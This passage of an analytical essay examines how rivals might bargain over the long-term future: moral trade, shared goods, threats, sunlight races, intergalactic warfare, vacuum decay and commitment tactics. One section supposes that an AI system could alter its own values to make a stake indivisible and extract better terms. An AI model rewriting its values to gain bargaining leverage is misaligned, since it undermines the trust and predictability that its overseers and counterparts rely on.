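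Ord suggests that a market for moral trade could have its own currency that people could spend only on moral services. This might reduce their discomfort about trading something sacred for something ordinary. Such a currency resembles the symbolic concessions that softened opposition in the experiments, though nobody seems to have tested it on a dispute over territory or power.

### Wanting different resources

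Trade is easiest between parties that want different things. Everyday values mostly concern what is near in space and time, such as family, health and familiar places. More exotic values, such as a wish to create as much happiness as possible, may not depend on where the happiness is. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a hypothetical case in which most of society turns the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards. A smaller group, which wants the greatest possible total of well-being, takes all the other galaxies within reach, so both groups get nearly everything they want.

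One name for this arrangement is a "stratified utopia", because the values pursued become more exotic in layers outward from Earth. Suppose nearby resources hold 99 per cent of the value for A, and distant ones hold 99 per cent of the value for B. Each gets 0.5 if they split every region equally, but 0.99 if each takes the region it prefers. Even a party with a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 per cent of the prize would accept this deal, because it could expect about 0.98 from fighting.

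The arrangement fails where both groups care about the same place. It can't settle who owns the Temple Mount, and a group that objects to suffering anywhere will object to suffering on Earth. The groups could also clash at the start, because settling distant galaxies first requires energy and materials from close to home. People whose values are partly linear may later want the distant resources too.

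Parties that want the same resources may be able to share them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. This could work for an indivisible stake, because both sides get value from the whole stake. In the running example, a shared society that achieved half of what each side wanted would be better for both than war.

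But the gains are small when both sides have linear values. If each side already controls half the resources, even a society that was almost perfect by both standards would only double the value each side gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred value systems, which probably doesn't exist.

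Similar values can make this kind of sharing harder. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob can probably each gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because no act of worship serves both gods.

### Caring about different outcomes

Two parties can also trade if they value resources differently depending on how the world turns out. Forethought's paper on early agreements, the source of the example about the United States and China, describes two such deals.

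Deals about material stakes depend on how many resources there will be to own. Suppose Annie and Bob each have 100 units of resources, and a future auction of stars has an even chance of giving each of them 10,000. Bob needs only 150 units to be fully satisfied, while Annie values every additional unit equally. Annie could promise Bob 50 units if the auction never happens, in return for 9,850 of his units if it does. Bob is then fully satisfied either way, and Annie risks 50 units for an even chance of gaining 9,850.

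Deals about normative stakes depend on the answer to a moral or philosophical question. For example, Ava might care more about having resources if objective moral facts exist, while Ben cares equally either way. Suppose each has 100 units, and both think there is a 50% chance that such facts exist. Each unit is worth 3 to Ava if they exist and 1 if they don't, and always 1 to Ben. They agree that Ben will give Ava 60 units if moral facts exist, and that Ava will give Ben 80 if they don't. Ava's expected value rises from 200 to 250, and Ben's rises from 100 to 110.

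The two sides have to agree before they know the answer, since whoever would have to pay has no reason to sign afterwards. They also need someone to decide the question. Forethought suggests that both sides could choose an AI model they trust, put it through agreed tests of fairness and rigour, and ask it a question they have worded in advance. The model could cancel the deal if it couldn't reach a conclusion.

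The same idea could improve on a coin toss for an indivisible stake. Suppose A and B each think the answer to a disputed question is equally likely to be yes or no. The stake is worth 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B if the answer is yes, and the reverse if it is no. A coin toss is worth 0.5 to each. If they instead agree that A gets the stake if the answer is yes and B gets it if the answer is no, the deal is worth 0.75 to each.

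The loser would also be less tempted to fight, because it loses only when it cares less about the stake. If A lost, war would be worth 0.24 to it instead of 0.48. But it would be hard to find a question on which two real rivals differ so neatly, and an arbiter that neither suspects of favouring the other.

### Paying for what everyone values

Parties with linear values can make much larger gains if they also value something in common. In an example from Forethought, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium.

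Suppose a galaxy of simulations is worth 1 to its owner, and a galaxy of consensium is worth 0.001 to everybody. If the owners act separately, they all choose simulations and get 1 each. If they all give up what they wanted most and choose consensium, there are a million galaxies of it, worth 1,000 to each person, which is a thousand times what they would get by acting separately.

With only two owners, the same trade would make both lose 99.8 per cent of the value they had, because two galaxies of consensium are worth only 0.002 to each. In general, the trade multiplies the value each party has by the number of parties, divided by how many times more they value the private good than consensium.

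| Parties that join | What each gets if all fund the shared good (1 without the trade) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Two rulers would gain from jointly funding a shared good only if each valued it more than half as much as the private one. Two countries with a billion citizens each could do much better if their governments taxed everyone to pay for goods that all the citizens valued. If both populations wanted the same shared good and both governments would spend nearly everything on it, neither side would have much reason to care who controlled the resources.

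Free riding makes this hard to arrange. In the example with a million people, someone who keeps their simulations while everyone else pays for consensium gets about 1,001 instead of 1,000. People could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone joins, but then one refusal would block it. If the contract requires only 900,000 signatures, most people can expect that their own signature won't change whether it succeeds.

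For instance, suppose the number of other people who sign is equally likely to be any number between 850,000 and 950,000. One more signature then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the result. Consensium from 900,000 galaxies is worth 900, so that chance is worth about 0.009 to the signer. But there is about an even chance that the contract would succeed anyway, in which case the signer has given up simulations worth 1 for almost nothing. On average, each person loses by signing, although everyone would be far better off if enough people signed.

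Forethought adds that people who expect such a contract might alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. It concludes that the best approach is probably a government that can tax people, combined with widely shared power. Rivals fighting over who will govern don't have that option yet.

Another suggestion is evidential cooperation in large worlds, which doesn't require many people on Earth to take part. If the universe contains huge numbers of agents who reason alike, each could treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Even a dictator might then fund shared goods, and free riding would be pointless because it would be evidence that the others were free riding too. But this works only for agents who accept this reasoning and believe that enough similar agents exist.

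The results also depend on people's values. Many people today seem to spend a fixed part of their income on good causes, whatever those causes achieve per dollar. If that continues, a deal that makes shared goods a million times cheaper won't lead people to spend more on them. Forethought is unsure which kind of values people will have in the far future.

### When the other side's future counts as a harm

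So far, each party has been indifferent to what the other does with its share, but some parties will care. One group might want to fill planets with wilderness, while another sees the suffering of wild animals as a terrible evil. Like the opponents of animal farming in the earlier example, the second group won't be content with planets of its own.

If each side thinks resources in the other's hands are bad enough, this can rule out a peaceful division, as very strong spite can. Suppose each side thinks a unit of resources in the other's hands is twice as bad as a unit in its own hands is good. If the whole prize is one unit, their two valuations add up to −1 however they divide it. A war that destroyed a fifth of the prize would raise the total to −0.8, so for any division, at least one side would rather fight than accept it.

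A deal about how each side uses its share could change this. Suppose each side agrees to give up the practices the other hates, and this makes its resources worth 10 per cent less to it. War is worth −0.16 to A and −0.64 to B, so both would now prefer any division to war, because even a side that received nothing would be spared the practices it hates.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues, from the viewpoint of people who want to reduce suffering, that rivals with different values may do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. For example, a minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could compensate the majority for treating those minds well, if the majority would give up little by doing so. This works when the harm is a by-product of what the other side wants. If one side values wilderness for its own sake and the other can't accept that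 it exists, they have nothing to exchange on that point.

### Threats

A party that can be paid to stop doing something has a reason to start doing it. Ord gives the example of someone who begins eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord doubts this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers made things worse.

That reply is less convincing when the other party can make a threat without waiting for an offer. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

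Even a few carried-out threats could do great damage. Suppose they use 1 per cent of all resources, and people use the other 99 per cent as well as possible. If bad things matter as much as good ones, the value of the future falls from 100 to 98. If bad things matter 100 times as much, it falls to −1, which is worse than having no future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that bad things deserve roughly four to ten times as much weight as good ones, which would put the result between 95 and 89.

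Even threats that nobody carries out can do harm. People with moral scruples may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples. Cooperation can also create new targets for threats, since a group that contributes to a shared good shows everyone what its members care about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice. Existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't prohibit all of them, which suggests that threats are hard to distinguish from offers. For example, if Bob pays Alice to close a cruel farm, the payment looks like moral trade if she was already running the farm, but like extortion if she opened it to get the payment. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what Alice would have done without the prospect of payment, which is the same problem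 of trust that Ord finds so difficult.

### When the stake is everything

If two countries dispute an island, the winner can pay the other side out of the rest of its wealth, but if the dispute is over control of the whole future, everything the two sides could offer each other is part of the stake. In the running example, B needs at least 0.32 to give way. If everything A owned outside the stake were worth only 0.05, A couldn't pay this in advance and could only promise to pay after it had won.

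Moral trade offers a way round the shortage, because A can compensate B by changing how it uses the stake. Suppose 40 per cent of the future's value to B depends on how digital minds are treated, and treating them well would reduce the future's value to A by only 1 per cent. A could take full control and promise to treat them well. The deal is worth 0.99 to A and 0.40 to B, so both prefer it to war, although B ends up owning nothing. Like any division of control, this fails if both sides care most about the same question.

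*Convergence and Compromise* gives good answers to two of the practical problems that limit moral trade today, trust and complexity. Superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts, so the parties wouldn't need to trust each other. It could also spend enormous amounts of time looking for trades that people would miss, using few resources compared with the gains. But unbreakable contracts could also make threats more dangerous, because Alice could bind herself to carry hers out.

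Moorhouse and MacAskill also recommend giving easily satisfied views the small share of resources they need. But trade requires that people with different views each have some power. If only a few people are in charge, there may be nobody to bargain for the views they don't hold. Under majority rule, a majority could ban something that matters enormously to a minority and hardly at all to anyone else.

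B therefore has to bargain for digital minds while A still wants to avoid a war. Once A has a decisive strategic advantage, it may be unwilling to make a concession that loses it even 1 per cent.

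## Could a division of space be defended?

A promise from a party with a decisive strategic advantage may be worthless, but a division of space does not depend on promises if each party can defend its own part. Each could do so if conditions were defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Known physics probably gives the defender an advantage in a war between galaxies. That advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars, and within the solar system a short head start could leave one party with nearly everything.

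### The race for sunlight

Jordan Stone, a space researcher at Imperial College London, divides the struggle for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, one actor might take control of Earth, probably with AI. If nobody does, an actor might take control of the Sun's energy in the second stage, or, if that doesn't happen either, of the galaxy in the third. Stone guesses that the first stage will settle about 70 per cent of the outcome and the second nearly all the rest.

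The second stage would be a race to build a swarm of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The collectors would power asteroid mines, which would supply material for more collectors. By Stone's figures, the collecting area would grow to about 80 times its original size after four years and 150 times after five. If the first actor spent $500 million on its original collectors, a rival that began four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

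The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the sunlight would have about 20 billion times as much power as humanity uses today. If two swarms each grew 80-fold every four years, roughly tripling every year, until they had taken all the sunlight, a four-year lead would give the leader about 99 per cent of it. A one-year lead would give it about three-quarters.

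Faster growth would make shorter leads decisive. Stone expects a complete swarm to take 20 to 60 years to build, but the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has questioned that range. If the machines doubled every month, they could take the planet Mercury apart in about four years, and a one-year lead would make the leader's swarm 4,000 times as large as its rival's. Kokotajlo thinks that for this reason no faction with the technology would let another start a year ahead. That makes a close race more likely, but it doesn't help a faction that lacks the technology.

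Sunlight is easy to divide in principle, but collectors near the Sun shade those farther out. They also need less material, because at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, a hundredth of the area blocks the same amount of light. Rivals could keep building closer in than each other until the heat stopped them. A dark panel at a tenth of Earth's distance would reach about 770 °C, hot enough to melt aluminium. A treaty that gave each side its own orbits could therefore leave the outer side without light, so the treaty would have to fix how much light each side may take. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but it does not cover shares of sunlight.

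Stone worries that a leader could pass off the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining, but gives this only about a 20 per cent chance of working, and even then not for long. A project that needed more engineering than the Apollo programme would be hard to hide.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up economic growth, doubts that the solar system adds much to the danger, because one actor might win on Earth first. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses, which leaves room for a leader to get very far ahead. Davidson also asks whether space favours the first mover in any way beyond the fact that growth feeds on itself everywhere. Shading seems to, though it matters only if the struggle is still undecided by then. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people who expect such swarms soon after AI automates research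 should think harder about what building one would take.

### Three weapons between galaxies

Suppose several powers get through this stage and settle different galaxies. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and its neighbour Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each side commands the energy of a whole galaxy and has reached the limits of technology under known physics. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender and would probably never wipe it out.

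The first weapon is a laser, which gives no warning because nothing travels faster than light. Millidge supposes that an attacker could focus 10³⁵ watts on a region a few hundred kilometres across. Tearing Earth apart takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules, so this beam would do it in about 2.5 milliseconds. Doing it in 10 microseconds, the figure Millidge gives, would take more power than all the stars in the galaxy give off.

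The laser's weakness is that the attacker has to aim it with old information. From Andromeda, the attacker sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway. But if a habitat changed its speed by 100 metres a second, it could be anywhere within about 1.7 light-years of where the attacker expected it after five million years. A beam wide enough to cover that whole region would be only a tenth as bright as sunlight on Earth.

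A careful defender would therefore spread its people and machines among billions of habitats on shifting orbits and fuel them with hydrogen taken from the stars. Millidge compares attacking such a civilisation to trying "to punch holes in a fog".

The second weapon is a projectile travelling at close to the speed of light. It can steer as it approaches, so it can hit moving habitats, but the light from its launch reaches the defender first. At 90 per cent of light speed, the defender gets one year of warning for every nine light-years, or about 280,000 years from Andromeda (Millidge says 250,000). At 99 per cent, the warning falls to about 25,000 years, though each projectile takes nearly five times as much energy to launch. The defender gets the full warning only if it spots the launch, and Millidge accepts that an attacker could partly hide launches among its other industrial activity.

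Instead of destroying the projectile, the defender can use lasers to blind its sensors and push it slightly off course, after which it will almost certainly fly on into empty space. An anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that deflecting a million-tonne projectile from one light-hour away would take about 10²⁰ joules. But the attacker had to give the projectile more than 10²⁶ joules, so even by the critique's estimate, the defender uses only about a millionth as much energy.

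Time is a bigger problem for the defender than energy. The critique allows about 4,000 seconds to deflect the projectile, the time it takes to cover the last light-hour. But the projectile follows closely behind its own light, so a defender that first sees it at that distance has only about 400 seconds left. The attacker can also make projectiles dodge at random, split into many smaller ones and arrive in waves. Defenders would need telescopes and laser stations far from whatever they wanted to protect. Millidge thinks the defender would probably keep the advantage.

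An invasion fleet is the least promising weapon because it has to slow down. If it brakes with rockets, it points its exhaust at the defender for thousands of years. To stop from 90 per cent of light speed with exhaust that leaves at a tenth of light speed, it would also need about 2.5 million tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives. A magnetic sail could instead brake using the drag of the thin gas between galaxies, but the defender could see the radiation it gave off. Any ships that survived would then have to fight a civilisation with all its industry nearby.

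### Equal, prepared and far apart

Millidge assumes that the two sides are equally strong, which, according to the critique, makes the result circular. That seems too harsh, because crossing millions of light-years takes a lot of resources whether or not the sides are equal. But their relative size still matters. Stone guesses that in a war between neighbouring star systems the attacker would have to use five times as many resources as the defender, and perhaps 20 times. At five to one, a party with less than a sixth of all resources wouldn't be safe from a rival that held the rest. At 20 to one, the limit is about 5 per cent. A party content with 1 per cent would need a defensive advantage of 99 to one, so bargains that give a party with satiable values only a small share may be hard to defend.

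Millidge also argues that an attacker would use more resources in a war than it could win. That depends on how long the winner could use what it captured. If an attacker put a galaxy's whole output into war for 10 million years and then held a second galaxy of the same size for 10 billion years, it would gain a thousand times the resources it had used. The defender is protected instead by the fact that the attacker would probably fail, however long it kept trying.

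Preparing for an attack also has drawbacks, because scattered habitats use energy less efficiently than collectors around a star, and minds spread over large distances think more slowly. Since a laser attack would come without warning, the defender has to accept these drawbacks all the time, much like the permanent cost of deterrence that worried Eisenhower.

An unprepared civilisation would be in great danger. Gwern argues in *Colder Wars* that mutually assured destruction won't work in outer space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. This is plausible for civilisations that live on a few planets, where one strike might leave nobody to retaliate, but less convincing for one that could lose many of its habitats and still strike back.

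The critique is right that Millidge's physics contains errors. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and one sent from mirrors a thousand kilometres wide would cover a region about 29 million kilometres in radius when it arrived. To focus infrared light on a spot 300 kilometres in radius, the attacker would need an array about two-thirds as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. (The critique gives a width at least a thousand times greater, which seems too large.) But even with the thousand-kilometre mirrors, a beam of 10³⁵ watts would tear Earth apart in about 14 hours.

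Millidge's idea of sheltering vital equipment behind a black hole also looks mistaken. The black hole would absorb a beam aimed straight at it, but light passing just outside it would bend into the space behind. An attacker that knew where the shelter was could aim past the edge and use the black hole to focus the beam.

Self-replicating probes are a more serious threat. In Millidge's account, an attacker would send them to hide in the damaged parts of the defender's galaxy, multiply, and build weapons there. If one tonne of machines doubled in mass every year, it would match the mass of Mercury in 68 years, before news of it could travel 100 light-years. The defender would need sensors and weapons near every place a probe could grow. Rob Wiblin, who retells Millidge's argument for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks this is feasible, but the surveillance would have to work almost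 perfectly even under bombardment.

Millidge says little about rivals within one galaxy, except that attack and defence would be more evenly balanced, though the defender would keep a small advantage. The table shows how much distance matters. The last two columns assume that a habitat changes its speed by 100 metres a second and that the attacker spreads the light of one Sun-like star over every place the habitat could be (author's own calculation).

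| Distance between rivals | Age of targeting information on impact | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | How far the habitat could have moved | Brightness of the beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 light-years | 9 years | 6 months | 28 million km | 115 times sunlight on Earth |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 111 years | 6.3 billion km | 0.2% of sunlight on Earth |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 1.7 light-years | Almost nothing |

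An attacker at the nearest star could heat every position the habitat might occupy to about 800 °C at once. The habitat would have to change its speed by more than 3 kilometres a second to be as safe from that one star as from all of Andromeda's lasers. Stone argues that neighbours could still defend themselves, because clouds of debris would absorb the first shots and repairs would take fewer resources than attacks. That may be right, but the five-to-one figure is only a guess, and neighbouring stars look much harder to defend than Millidge's "small advantage" suggests.

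All of this assumes known physics. Wormholes or faster-than-light travel would remove the distances that protect the defender. Millidge also leaves out alliances, espionage and attempts to win over the other side's population, and discusses hacking only in a footnote, stating that cryptography favours defenders.

### Weapons that would destroy every share

A party that could defend its territory perfectly might still be endangered by what others did in theirs. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists dangers that could spread throughout a galaxy, including self-replicating weapons and experiments that change the laws of physics. Others have called this idea the "vulnerable universe" hypothesis. The name echoes Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation.

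The argument depends on the number of independent actors. If each settled star system had a one-in-a-million chance of ever destroying the galaxy, the total risk would be about 1 per cent with 10,000 systems, 63 per cent with a million, and close to 100 per cent with 10 million. The risk grows this way only if the star systems act independently. If one AI governed all of them, they might all be safe or all be dangerous.

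One reader of Stone's essay objected that a civilisation able to reach other stars would already have superintelligent AI to prevent such acts and could restore whatever it lost from distant backups. Stone replied that the first ships might leave before such AI existed and that some weapons would leave no backups.

Vacuum decay is the clearest example. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If something pushed one small region into a lower state, that region would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 105 physicists, 20 of whom responded. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 per cent chance that decay is physically possible.

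They disagreed more sharply about whether any technology could trigger it. Eleven said the chance was zero even if decay is possible, and five put it at 90 per cent or more. The paper reports an average of 18.8 per cent, but these answers imply an average of at least 25 per cent. Almost nobody held a view near the average. Some of those who answered zero argued that the heat of the early universe or some later violent event would already have triggered decay.

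*Destroying the universe*, a detailed look at the physics, finds that argument weak. Natural collisions usually involve only two particles at a time, so they reveal little about what engineers could do with many. The energy needed might be less than a kilojoule, but engineers would have to supply it as a huge number of Higgs particles converging in one precise pattern, and nobody knows how to do that. Another possible route is to make a tiny black hole, but that might take a particle accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way, and the black hole might not trigger decay. The essay puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger decay by any method at about 25 per cent. Much of that probability comes from physics that nobody understands yet, so the estimate is very uncertain.

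If such a weapon is possible, safety could be indivisible even though territory is not. In the running example, the two sides can together expect 0.80 from war. Suppose that leaving both in power adds a 25 per cent risk that one of them eventually destroys everything, while a single winner would pose no such risk. Any partition is then worth 0.75 in total, so at least one side would rather fight. In general, partition is worse than war when the extra risk exceeds the share of the prize that war would destroy. A shared enforcer that prevented dangerous experiments could lower this risk without taking territory from either side.

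A weak party might deter conquest by threatening to use the same weapon. But this works only if every party wants the universe to survive. Stone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galaxy would be to end suffering on a vast scale, and someone with that aim would have no reason to hold back.

*Destroying the universe* points out that settlers already moving outward at close to the speed of light could stay ahead of even vacuum decay, so some of the most distant galaxies would survive.

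### The race to settle first

If nobody could drive out an established civilisation, a partition between galaxies would be self-enforcing. Wiblin expects a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first. But that security also raises the value of getting there first. Wiblin describes the settlement phase as a "cosmic land grab" that might last a few million years and decide who owns what almost permanently.

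The galaxies will stay within reach for billions of years, so every party could wait a century before leaving and lose very little. But a party that waited while others left could lose everything, because if two fleets leave the solar system at the same speed, the one that leaves first reaches every star first, however small its lead.

A faster fleet can make up for a late start. If one party's ships leave at 90 per cent of light speed and its rival's ships leave 100 years later at 99 per cent, the rival's ships overtake them after about 990 light-years and can reach most of the galaxy first. This gives the parties less reason to send slow ships early and more reason to compete over technology and energy at home.

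Arriving first may not be enough to hold a star either. Stone estimates that settlers would need about 20 years to build a basic swarm of collectors around a new star and would have little protection until then. If two parties traveled at the same speed and left less than 20 years apart, the second could attack the first at every star they both wanted. Millidge likewise expects short wars in galaxies that two groups reach at about the same time.

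Fighting could also start before anyone leaves Earth. A war on Earth would destroy almost none of the cosmic resources, so by Powell's condition for preventive war, a party with resource-linear values could find even a small expected loss of territory worth fighting over. A party that cared mostly about people alive today would have much more to lose from such a war.

Rivals could agree on a partition in advance, for example by giving each party a different set of galaxies. Defence-dominance would protect that agreement only after the parties had settled their galaxies. Before then, whoever controlled the swarm around the Sun could use its power to launch ships and stop other parties from launching theirs. The rivals would therefore have to keep the Sun's energy divided at least until every fleet was beyond the others' reach.

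## Can an agent gain by making its own stake indivisible?

A party that can't accept part of a prize may get a better offer than one that can, because its rival has to concede more to avoid a fight. A party therefore has a reason to make the prize indivisible. A leader can do this by committing to a claim on the whole prize, and an AI system that can alter its own values could make itself stop valuing a partial share. The tactic can work against a rival that can only offer shares. It backfires if the rival can offer to draw lots, and if both sides try it, they may end up in a war neither wanted.

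### Leaders trapped by their own claims

In *Constructing Indivisibility*, Goddard (2009) argues that a territory usually becomes indivisible as a side effect of the arguments leaders use to gain an advantage. Arguments that appeal strongly to one group and not at all to another can lock leaders into positions where they can't recognise the other side's claim. Other arguments build ties between the two sides.

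Jerusalem is one of Goddard's two main cases. After Israel annexed the east of the city in 1967, its leaders were still willing to divide religious and even political sovereignty there, according to *Jerusalem, Indivisible* (Goddard, 2009). Politicians of the left and right then pledged to keep the eastern half, governments encouraged Jews to settle in it, and a 1980 law declared the "complete and united" city to be Israel's capital. Goddard writes that division had become impossible by the Camp David talks of 2000. The settlements and the law contributed to this, so it's hard to say how much was due to rhetoric alone.

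The other case is Ulster, where the conflict killed 3,624 people. Yet *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)* (Goddard, 2009) describes growing confidence in a permanent peace there from 1998 onward. That year's agreement kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority of its people wanted, and let them be British, Irish or both. Neither side had to give up its hopes, but they reached these terms only after almost a century of conflict.

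Hassner gives time a larger role. In *The Path to Intractability* (Hassner, 2006), he argues that as a dispute ages, ordinary territory comes closer to meeting his three conditions for sacred places. This can happen even to land with little economic or military value. He thinks nobody can predict when a dispute will end, but that observers can forecast which young disputes will be hard to resolve. They can look at how the parties see the territory at the start, and at physical obstacles to expanding and settling there.

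Attachment to an undivided place doesn't always lead to conflict. In *Territoriality and Beyond* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), Charli Carpenter gives the example of Tuzla, a Bosnian city that avoided major ethnic clashes during the war of the 1990s. Its mayor told people that they were citizens of one city rather than members of rival groups, and they agreed.

A negotiator who visibly can't retreat may get more than one who can, although Goddard treats being trapped as an unintended drawback of seeking an advantage.

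### Tying one's own hands

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why with the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he just says he won't go higher, so he makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

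The buyer could instead make the house less valuable to himself. If he likes it because it is close to his business, he could move the business. The seller would then have to accept $16,000, but the buyer would be no better off, because he would be paying less for a house he wanted less. Similarly, an AI system that changes its values to get a better deal may win more of the prize, but the result may be no better by its original values.

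The bet also has a weakness, because the seller could pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer from it. A change of values may be harder to undo, because there is no third party to pay and the changed agent may not want its old values back.

Real negotiators use looser versions of the bet. Union officials may persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less than $2 an hour, so the employer can see that the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted less. Governments stir up public opinion before a conference for the same purpose. A party can also send an agent whose instructions are hard to change, or one with different incentives. For example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

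Schelling adds that a commitment is more convincing if it rests on a principle. Hardly anyone would believe that a union could accept $2.07½ but not $2.02¼ unless the figure came from a rule such as profit sharing. This may be why leaders make the kind of claims that Goddard describes. "This land is ours by right" is a stronger bargaining position than "we want 63 per cent of it", and it is much harder to back down from.

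A party can even gain by keeping two disputes separate. In one of Schelling's examples, two projects each cost 3, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Each project must be done by one party alone, and neither party can pay the other. If they discuss the projects separately, B has to do both, because A would lose by doing either, so A gains 4 and B gains 2. If B can link the projects and refuse to do one unless A does the other, A gains 1 and B gains 5. A therefore does better if each project remains a separate, indivisible item.

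With any of these tactics, a negotiator may take a fixed position that the other side can't accept without losing too much, and the two sides rarely know how firm a commitment is.

### Changing the shape of one's values

Economists often predict the result of bargaining with the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The solution is the deal with the largest product of the two parties' gains. Each party's gain is what the deal is worth to it minus what it would get without a deal.

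Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. B values its share linearly, while A values its share at the square root, so the first part of the share matters most to A. If A's share is x, the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their values, √x × (1 − x), which is greatest when x is one third. A gets less than half because it is more averse to the risk of ending up with nothing.

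The next table shows what A gets if it changes its curve before the talks, and how A would value that result under its original square-root curve (author's own calculation).

| Curve A adopts | Result if they can only divide | Value to A's original self | Result if they can also draw lots | Value to A's original self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (no change) | One third | 0.58 | One third | 0.58 |
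| Linear | Half | 0.71 | Half | 0.71 |
| Square | Two thirds | 0.82 | Even chance of the whole prize | 0.50 |

If the rivals can only divide the prize, A gains by becoming linear and gains more by becoming risk-seeking. But with a squared curve, A prefers an even chance of everything to a sure two thirds, which it values at only 0.44. B also prefers an even chance to a sure third. The Nash solution is then a coin toss, which A's original self values at 0.50, less than the 0.58 it would have had without changing. In this model, A should stop at linear if B can offer a coin toss.

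Ruling out random draws during the talks might not be enough to protect A's gain. Once A has its two thirds, B could offer to toss a coin for the whole prize, and the changed A would accept. By its original preferences, A would be trading a result worth 0.82 for a gamble worth 0.50. To keep what it had won, A would have to change back before B made the offer, or bind itself never to gamble.

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which people lie about their values instead of changing them. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarises the main results. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler showed in 1981 that a bargainer does better when its opponent is more risk-averse. Crawford and Varian showed in 1979 that if both sides can report any utility function that isn't risk-loving, each does best to report the least risk-averse one, whatever the other does.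 With a single good to divide, both report linear utility and each gets half.

Bargainers can lie about their tastes without wasting anything, even when there are several goods and neither side knows the other's tastes. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, showed that under several bargaining rules, including Nash's, two bargainers who lie can reach the same division as honest people who start with equal incomes and trade in a market. Other outcomes are also possible, so the result suggests only that lying isn't always wasteful.

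The results change once people can claim to like risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, allowed such claims and assumed that a coin toss would decide who got everything whenever the two reported curves ruled out the usual solution. For the pair of curves in the example above, which Gómez also used, any split that gives the square-root agent between a quarter and a half of the prize can be an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own report. Whoever commits first can choose among these splits. But the square-root agent can't get more than half this way, because its linear rival would rather toss the coin.

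### When failure means war

In these examples, both sides get nothing if the talks fail. In the running example, they go to war instead, which is worth 0.48 to a linear A and 0.32 to a linear B. The next table keeps B linear and changes only A's curve (author's calculation, again using Nash's rule).

| A's curve | A's share if they can only divide | A's chance of the whole prize if they can only draw lots |
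|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Linear | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Square | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Fourth power | No deal, so war | 0.46 |

The first column of results shows that A gains by making its stake harder to divide, but loses if it goes so far that no division is acceptable to both sides. B will concede at most 0.68. With a squared curve, A insists on at least 0.62, so any deal must fall between 0.62 and 0.68, near the most B will concede. With a fourth-power curve, A insists on at least 0.70, which is more than B will concede, so the stake has become indivisible.

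In a draw, the effect is reversed. An agent that likes risk loses more from the damage of war (59 per cent of the prize's value on a fourth-power curve), so it will accept worse odds in the draw to avoid war. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found more generally that when an agreement may leave a party worse off than no agreement would, as losing a draw does, a more risk-averse party gets better terms.

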